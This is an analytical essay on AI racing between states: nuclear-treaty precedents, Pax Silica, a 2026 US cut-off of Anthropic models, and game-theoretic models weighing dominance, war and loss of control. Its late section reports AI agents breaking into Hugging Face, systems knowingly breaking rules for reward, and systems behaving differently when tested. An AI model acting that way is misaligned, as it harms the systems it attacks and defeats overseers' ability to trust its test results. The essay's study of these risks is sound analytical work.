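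The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, made this sharing part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised them help with it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, though those that joined had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

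The members got some of what they bargained for. About thirty countries now have nuclear power stations, and many more use radioactive materials in medicine. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Non-nuclear states also benefited from this limited spread, because each had one less reason to fear its neighbours. Disarmament has gone less well. The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have arsenals, and the treaty sets no deadline for giving them up.

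The five also kept more control. Each can block any amendment to the treaty. The other members' best leverage was a clause that required all members to decide, after twenty-five years, whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban the following year, but the United States and China have never ratified it, and it still isn't in force.

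### India's refusal

India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. It objected that the treaty permanently divided countries according to whether they had tested a bomb by a certain date, and put much heavier duties on those that hadn't. China had fought a war with India in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, so the treaty would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India to build any. India sought security guarantees from the great powers but got none that satisfied it.

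India's motives were mixed. A country can object to inequality because it wants equal restraint or because it wants the same weapons, and India later tested a nuclear device, in 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The programme was meant to make restraint attractive, but the test gave its sponsors a reason to share less, and exporting countries tightened their rules.

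India also learned that it couldn't rely on a supplier's promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel the Tarapur nuclear power station near Mumbai for thirty years. In 1978 Congress banned such exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and France eventually took over the supply. Congress had an understandable reason, but Indians had no vote in its decision. In 2008, when India was a much more valuable trading partner, the exporting countries exempted it from their rules, although it still hadn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested more bombs in 1998.

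In one respect, this history supports the AI proposals, because nearly every country eventually joined the treaty, and many clearly thought it was in their interest. Their consent was meaningful because they had alternatives. A country could refuse, as India did, and lose some trade without being conquered. It could look to either of two superpowers for protection, and a member could leave on three months' notice. A country that received an offer from the holder of a decisive lead would have no second superpower to turn to, and if it wanted to build its own superintelligence, it would not be free to refuse.

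### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to a benefit-sharing coalition in AI so far is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and AI systems. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

Pax Silica replaced a much stricter approach. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, with India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates in the second. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* reports that these countries resented the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a complete reversal, since it promised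 partners access to the whole range of AI technology, with no licensing requirement yet. India, which had stayed out of the nuclear treaty for over half a century, joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Telegraph India's *India joins US-led Pax Silica club* quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, as saying that the two countries were rejecting "weaponised dependency".

The *Pax Silica Declaration* makes only a weak promise, that its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". It doesn't specify who decides which partners are trusted or what a partner can do if its access stops, and it gives nobody a vote. The Atlantic Council reports that signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI, but that foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that sell it.

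Partners have also faced pressure over their own policies. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that it commits them to favour growth over strict regulation. In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter to those 35 countries, but couldn't establish whether the State Department would send it. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft would make countries choose between Pax Silica and a rival Chinese organisation, both of which Kazakhstan had joined. Brookings notes that the draft doesn't name China and rules out any "duplicative" initiative that conflicts with American expectations, which might include a joint project by Europe, Japan and South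 Korea.

In November, ten governments, including those of India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text, which calls protecting sensitive technology "a shared endeavor" and promises working groups. These groups could give the signatories a share in control if they gained the power to make decisions, but the declaration doesn't grant them that power. The European Union, which had joined Pax Silica in June, isn't among the signatories.

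### Eighteen days in June

The European Union and several of its members joined Pax Silica at an awkward moment, about two weeks into an American order that barred foreigners from two powerful AI models. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the order gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weaknesses this exposed were minor.

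The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A few American cybersecurity firms had already regained access to Mythos 5, according to DW, and Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He may only have meant that it was secure, but users outside the United States, such as a hospital in Lisbon, would want to know which interests he meant.

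Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that concerns within the government also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and calls the result an "ad-hoc licensing regime". The Commerce Department could still withdraw access when it saw fit. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

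The Union's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first approved partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, the Union could still use an earlier OpenAI model built for cybersecurity. But a defender who gets a tool for finding software flaws three months late may spend those months exposed to flaws that others already know about.

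American customers lost Fable too, but people inside the country have ways to challenge the government's decisions that foreigners mostly lack. In a separate dispute, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reports that one court struck down part of the government's action in August, but another upheld a second designation in September. Foreign governments had to rely on persuasion. The same report notes that the June cut-off reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reported that António Costa, president of the European Council, put AI sovereignty on the agenda for a November summit in Dublin.

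### A promise about a stronger AI

The events of 2026 are limited evidence about how a winner would treat other countries. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, the government gave security as its reason, and Pax Silica had never promised anyone a particular model. Another administration might behave differently. The episode still shows that a democratic government can cut off its closest allies overnight without consulting them, even when it wishes them no harm.

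More powerful systems would probably give the winner stronger reasons not to share them. If a model that finds software flaws was too dangerous to share with allies, one that could design weapons would be even more so. But the winner could send medicines abroad, such as a new cancer drug, without sending the AI that designed them. A winner with no rivals left would also worry less about leaks, and might lose little by being generous. The delays over Mythos are therefore better evidence about promises of access to AI systems than about promises of health or income.

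They also came when the United States still needed its partners. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips that the American industry can't do without. It advises them not to use this as a threat, but Washington has reason to keep them content even if they never mention it. A superintelligence might help its owner replace those suppliers within a few years. Partners that want a veto over how a decisive lead is used would need to secure both the veto and a means of enforcing it before then, such as chips and copies of the models on their own soil. The European Commission's current tender for large AI computing centres offers up to €10 billion of public money, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

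## How the choice changes with the risk estimates

Two governments could disagree about whether a coalition should try to win even if they agreed exactly on how bad it would be to depend on that coalition once it was dominant, and how much worse it would be to depend on its rival. One might expect a clear winner to prevent a catastrophe, while the other expects that trying to win would cause one.

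### One set of weights, two answers

Suppose a reader considers dominance by her own side a quarter as bad as catastrophe (F = 0.25) and dominance by a rival half as bad (A = 0.5). She counts war on a catastrophic scale in full (ω = 1). As in some of the earlier invented examples, a lead raises the chance that her own side dominates from 0.20 to 0.70 and cuts the chance that a rival does from 0.20 to 0.05.

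The extra dominance by her own side adds 0.125 (0.25 × 0.50) to the expected harm, while protection from the rival removes 0.075 (0.5 × 0.15). The net increase is 0.05, so the lead is worth seeking only if it cuts the combined risk of war and loss of control by more than five percentage points.

An optimist about the lead expects, like Aschenbrenner, that a country well ahead will have time to stop and make its systems safe. He thinks a lead would cut the combined risk from 30% to 15%. A pessimist thinks the bid would raise the risk from 15% to 40%, because she expects rivals to sabotage the leader's project and the leader to let AI systems design their successors faster than anyone can check them.

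| | Catastrophe | Own side dominates | Rival dominates | Peaceful balance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, balance of power | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Optimist, lead | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Pessimist, balance of power | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Pessimist, bid for a lead | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.56 |

In the last row, the chance that one's own side dominates reaches only 55%, because catastrophe already accounts for 40%. Although the optimist and the pessimist dislike domination equally, the optimist should seek the lead and the pessimist should oppose seeking it.

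A reader who can't decide between the optimist's and the pessimist's views should consider how bad each mistake would be, as well as which view is more likely. Seeking the lead is the worse choice by 0.26 if the pessimist is right, and refusing it is worse by 0.10 if the optimist is right. With these figures, the reader would have to be about 72% confident in the optimist's view before seeking the lead became the better choice.

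### How far the weights can move the answer

The next table keeps the same changes in dominance and varies F and A. Each entry is the number of percentage points by which a lead must reduce catastrophic risk to break even. A negative entry means the reader would accept an increase of that size.

| | A = 0.1 | A = 0.5 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | −1.5 | −7.5 | −15 |
| F = 0.10 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
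| F = 0.25 | 11 | 5 | −2.5 |
| F = 0.50 | 23.5 | 17.5 | 10 |

The optimist expects a cut of 15 points, so he would favour the lead with most of these weights. He would change his mind only if he thought his own side's dominance was half as bad as catastrophe and the rival's dominance was no worse than his own side's. The pessimist would reject the lead with every pair of weights in the table. Even if she saw no harm in her own side's dominance, she would support the lead only if she thought the rival's dominance was at least about 1.7 times as bad as catastrophe.

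The weights matter most to people with intermediate risk estimates. If a lead would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, it makes sense only when F is at most 0.3 × A. For someone with an A of 0.5, that limit is 0.15, so they would support a lead if their F were 0.10 and oppose it if their F were 0.20.

The break-even point varies by 38.5 percentage points across the table, and the optimist's and pessimist's risk estimates differ by 40. A disagreement about weights can therefore matter about as much as one about risk, but only if people disagree greatly about both weights. The 38.5-point gap is between someone who thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as catastrophe and sees no harm in their own side's dominance, and someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a tenth as bad as catastrophe and their own side's dominance half as bad.

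### Beliefs that come as a package

A belief about AI usually affects several numbers in the table, so changing one usually means changing others. Katzke and Futerman build their case against racing on this point. They accept race supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. Then they ask what else would follow from those assumptions.

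If AI improved gradually, rivals could catch up or intervene before anyone gained a decisive advantage, so such an advantage probably requires a very fast jump in ability. But methods for controlling weaker systems are also most likely to fail during a fast jump, when there is the least time to replace them. So anyone who raises f (the chance that their own side becomes dominant) because they expect such a jump should probably also raise k (the chance of losing control). Losing control would also be especially dangerous if the system could defeat any army.

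The same belief affects the chance of war, because a rival that understood what was at stake would see the project as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid an attack. The rival might not realise that superintelligence matters, but then there would be nobody to race against. The leader might keep its project secret, which would be hard with so many people and such large data centres involved. Or the rival might expect to win the race, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. If rivals can steal the leader's work by spying, the lead disappears, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

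This is a good reason to distrust any estimate in which a lead brings dominance and changes nothing else, but it doesn't show how much the other risks would rise. A reader could accept the argument and still think a close race between two frightened governments would be more dangerous than an early American victory.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more reasons to expect a race to raise k. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system is becoming dangerous, which are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research themselves. Both points could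 be true, but such systems wouldn't necessarily help two governments negotiate a treaty or a legislature debate a law.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that making AI obey its operators would address only one of five catastrophic risks. The others are that someone uses obedient AI to rule the world, that fear of losing starts a war, that many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse, and that people gradually hand power to machines that each do what they are told. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. But these risks don't all belong in k. Preventive war belongs in w, and a dictator who rules the world with obedient AI belongs in f, the chance that one's own side dominates, or r, the chance that a rival does. Counting the dictator as a loss of control too would make racing look worse than it is.

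### Who would spend the safety margin

The optimist's case depends on the leader using its extra time for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

To add this doubt to the example, suppose a careful leader would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 15%, while a careless one would leave it at 30%. The lead then passes the five-point test only if the leader has more than a one-in-three chance of being careful. If a careless leader would raise the risk to 40%, that chance must exceed 60%. Supporters of an American lead therefore need to judge how careful future American governments would be, as well as how risky AI is, since the government that starts a project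 may not be the one that finishes it.

Competition between companies raises a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In markets up to a critical size, the firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, but in larger markets they race even though reaching it has negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI ends in disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government that gave its companies more chips to secure a lead could therefore make them safer or more dangerous. The model covers firms rather than states and doesn't include a rival country's army, so it bears on k but not on w.

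The chance of war is even harder to estimate. Because AI's effect on military strength is so hard to measure, Rendall and colleagues think two countries could both go to war expecting to win. One might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its command systems. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a country falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Governments could face these dangers in a slower competition too, but they would have less time to deal with them in a race.

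### Whether a rival would hold back

So far, the rival's plans have been treated as fixed, but a country's decision to race can change them. The case for holding back depends on whether the rival would hold back too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a payoff table that represents the view of people who favour racing, then revise it three times. The numbers show only how a country ranks the outcomes.

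| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only the rival races | Only this country races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive lead | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the top two rows, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice in the third row, but even there the slightest distrust would make a country race. It loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races.

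Only the last row gives a country a reason to hold back. It describes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. The argument against racing therefore relies more on the benefits of cooperation, and less on the dangers of a race, than it first appears to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe many forms cooperation could take, such as joint safety research and shared rules for testing, but they don't estimate how likely governments are to agree to cooperate.

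Holding back alone is the worst outcome in every row, which assumes that a country fears a rival's victory more than a race. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set this possibility aside. Including it could change the ranking. Suppose a race between two countries has a 0.40 chance of ending in catastrophe and a 0.30 chance of dominance by each side. If only the rival races, there is a 0.30 chance of catastrophe and a 0.70 chance that the rival dominates. A country that saw no harm in its own victory (F = 0) should then hold back alone if its A was below 0.25. If it disliked its own victory enough to set F at 0.25, that threshold would rise to about 0.44. Someone who fears the rival a good deal can therefore still reasonably favor unilateral restraint if they also dislike their own side's power.

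Katzke and Futerman also call the situation a trust dilemma, and conclude that even very imperfect inspections could make cooperation possible. How imperfect they can be depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that a country should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country would need to see at least an even chance.

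In their example of an American government on the verge of building superintelligence, building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and a Chinese superintelligence would be just as bad. The United States should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance of China building one is below 10%. Under the payoff table, holding back would make sense even if that chance were almost 90%. The thresholds differ because the United States can still finish first in the example and so avoid most of the dangers of a long race. A treaty that seemed safe enough while both countries were years away might therefore look much too weak to a government that thought it was months from winning.

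Katzke and Futerman were fairly hopeful about inspections because they expected a superintelligence project to look different from ordinary commercial AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy. That was easier to assume in 2024 than it is now. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, play a crucial role in building AI. If ordinary commercial products can do this work, inspectors will find it harder to tell a forbidden project from permitted business, and companies will risk exposing more secrets by letting them in.

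### A moratorium that somebody still wins

Roussel and colleagues quantify the same choice between racing and pausing. They find four possible "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each country pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind it races.

With the settings described earlier, two evenly matched countries are in Safe Harmony if A is below about 0.10, Trust if it is between 0.10 and 0.39, and Preemption if it is above 0.39. Subversion occurs only when one country is clearly ahead. If one country has a 90% chance of winning when both behave alike, it should pause even against a racing rival as long as its A is no more than about 0.51. The other country should race even against a pausing rival if its A is above about 0.21. So two countries that both set A at 0.45 would race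 if they were evenly matched, but if one had this lead, it would pause and the other would try to overtake it. The leader's chance of winning would then fall from 90% to about 67%.

The word "pause" is slightly misleading, because a country that pauses in this model still develops superintelligence, more slowly and with no risk of losing control, and can still win. Even if both countries pause, one of them eventually succeeds, and if the winner takes everything, the other ends up at its mercy. The moratorium therefore removes k but leaves f and r unchanged. Someone in Kenya would still expect to live under an American or a Chinese superpower. The model doesn't test the treaties that would keep everyone from building superintelligence for decades.

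It also has no separate term for war, so it leaves out attacks such as the bombing of a data centre. The only catastrophe it includes comes from an unsafe winner. Adding the risk that a race leads to war would usually strengthen the case for a mutual pause. But a country that paused alone might still end up at war if it decided to attack its rival before the rival won.

### Where the 15% comes from

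Roussel and colleagues call the 15% risk of catastrophe in their model an evidence-based estimate, but none of the survey results they cite is 15%. They report a median forecast of about 5% for human extinction. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers that they cite, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. They also cite an earlier survey in which the estimated chance of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes was 31%.

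A figure of 15% is somewhere in the middle, but it isn't the result of a calculation. The share of researchers who worry about a risk isn't the size of that risk, and an outcome can be bad without being catastrophic. Survey answers also depend on the question. Rendall and colleagues report from the same large survey that 40% of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That sounds far more alarming, but AI could seek power without getting it.

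The model also assumes that pausing is perfectly safe, so it counts the whole figure as risk added by racing. But a researcher who puts the chance of disaster from advanced AI at 15% may think most of that risk would remain however carefully people built it. If careful development had a 10% chance of catastrophe, racing would add only five percentage points.

The table uses the paper's formulas to show what happens with other risk estimates. It assumes two evenly matched countries and keeps the other settings the same.

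| Risk of catastrophe if a racing country wins | Its chance of beating a rival that pauses | Keep a mutual pause if A is at most | Pause alone if A is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 15% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.63 | 0.04 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep but makes pausing alone harder to justify. This is because the model assumes that a country gains an advantage in proportion to the safety it gives up, so a more reckless rival is also more likely to win. In reality, skipping a safety test might save a week and add a lot of danger, or save a year and add very little. The result for a country acting alone depends heavily on this assumption, and the surveys contain no evidence about it.

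A government also has less reason to cut corners when it is less sure that doing so would bring victory. If we double the model's measure of uncertainty about who would win and keep the risk at 15%, a racing country's chance of beating an equal that pauses falls from 82% to 68%. The limits on A rise to about 0.57 for a mutual pause and 0.32 for pausing alone.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly regard loss of control as a grave danger. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, along with opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. But in their model, a moratorium depends on governments thinking a catastrophe would be much worse than losing to a rival, and a worried public may fear both. Official concern hasn't grown consistently either. Rendall and colleagues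 describe how, in early 2025, the American government set out to dismiss its probationary employees, who included most of the federal staff working on AI.

### Whose domination these arguments count

All four papers that compare racing with restraint between states take domination by a rival into account, but they contain much less about what victory would do to everyone else.

| Source | Dominance by a rival | Dominance over other countries by one's own side | Dominance at home |
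|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | As bad as loss of control in their example | Mainly as a reason for rivals to attack | One of the three main dangers |
| *Against racing to AGI* | The worst-ranked outcome for a country | Only if the winner misuses its power | Only as misuse by whoever controls the AI |
| Roussel and colleagues | The price of losing safely | No loss, since winning safely is the best outcome | Not included |
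| Rendall and colleagues | The danger of being overtaken | Not a separate danger | A possible result of an American monopoly |

The gap fits the purpose of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who aim to persuade governments that racing is against their own interests. They set aside whether a country ought to race for the good of the world, but add that their arguments would also count against racing on moral grounds.

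Adding F would generally strengthen their case. In the pessimist's example, the bid for a lead is worse than a balance by 0.175 even with F at zero, and by about 0.26 with F at 0.25. F matters much less when the alternative would also end in domination. In the moratorium model, adding a loss for the winner's power over other countries would hardly affect the choice, because somebody gains that power whether the countries race or pause.

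### What 2026 adds

The clearest new evidence on loss of control is the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations by OpenAI and by METR, a group that tests AI systems, as evidence that AI already knowingly breaks rules to get the rewards it was trained to seek. They also note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, so good test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

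The attack should raise most people's estimate of k, though perhaps not by much. Breaking into a company's computers falls far short of permanently escaping human control, and an AI that cheats to get a better score may have no wider goals. The attack is even weaker evidence about whether to seek a lead, because that choice depends on how k differs between a lead and a balance of power. If the attack raises k by five percentage points in both cases, the choice stays the same.

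The news could even push the two sides further apart, by making each more confident in the strategy they already preferred. Suppose all of the catastrophic risk in the first example comes from loss of control, and the attack leads everyone to raise their estimates by a third. The optimist now thinks a lead would cut the risk from 40% to 20%, so its benefit has grown from 15 points to 20. The pessimist now thinks a bid would raise the risk from 20% to about 53%, so its harm has grown from 25 points to 33.

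Evidence about what caused the attack would be more useful. If OpenAI's engineers had skipped precautions because a competitor was close behind, that would support the optimist's claim that a comfortable lead makes developers safer. If the agents had broken out despite every precaution the engineers could think of, extra time would look less valuable unless researchers could use it to invent better methods. The attack happened without a government crash programme, so even a country that refused to race would face the problem.

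OpenAI also paused some of its training runs in 2026 while it worked on safeguards. This shows that a company can stop when it has a visible problem, despite having competitors, so it is slight evidence that a leader might use its lead to work on safety. But a company that pauses temporarily gives up much less than a country that lets a rival reach superintelligence first. The pauses could also point to a higher k, since a developer with its systems firmly under control would have had less reason to stop.

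The third piece of evidence is the size of the American lead, which affects several terms at once. Scher and colleagues estimate the lead at about six months, far short of the roughly two years Aschenbrenner wanted. A single safety stop of the length he had in mind would use up the entire six months.

A bid for domination is also less likely to succeed if the lead is narrow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage might require AI that is many generations ahead of a rival's. Catching up may be easier than staying ahead, because followers can train their systems on a leading model's answers or steal the model itself. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that keeping out the most capable governments takes level five.

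Suppose a bid made now would raise the bidder's chance of dominance only from 0.20 to 0.40 and cut a rival's only from 0.20 to 0.15. With F at 0.25 and A at 0.5, the bid would need to cut catastrophic risk by just 2.5 percentage points, half as much as before. Because the bid changes each side's chance of dominance by less, the weights matter less and the choice depends almost entirely on w and k. But even this smaller cut in risk may be hard to achieve, because it was supposed to come from having time to spare.

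Amodei thinks China is several years behind in mass-producing the most advanced chips, even if its models are much closer to American ones. If progress comes to depend mainly on the number of chips a country has, the American lead could widen again. If it depends on better algorithms, which spread through published papers, stolen files and people changing jobs, the lead may be shorter than six months.
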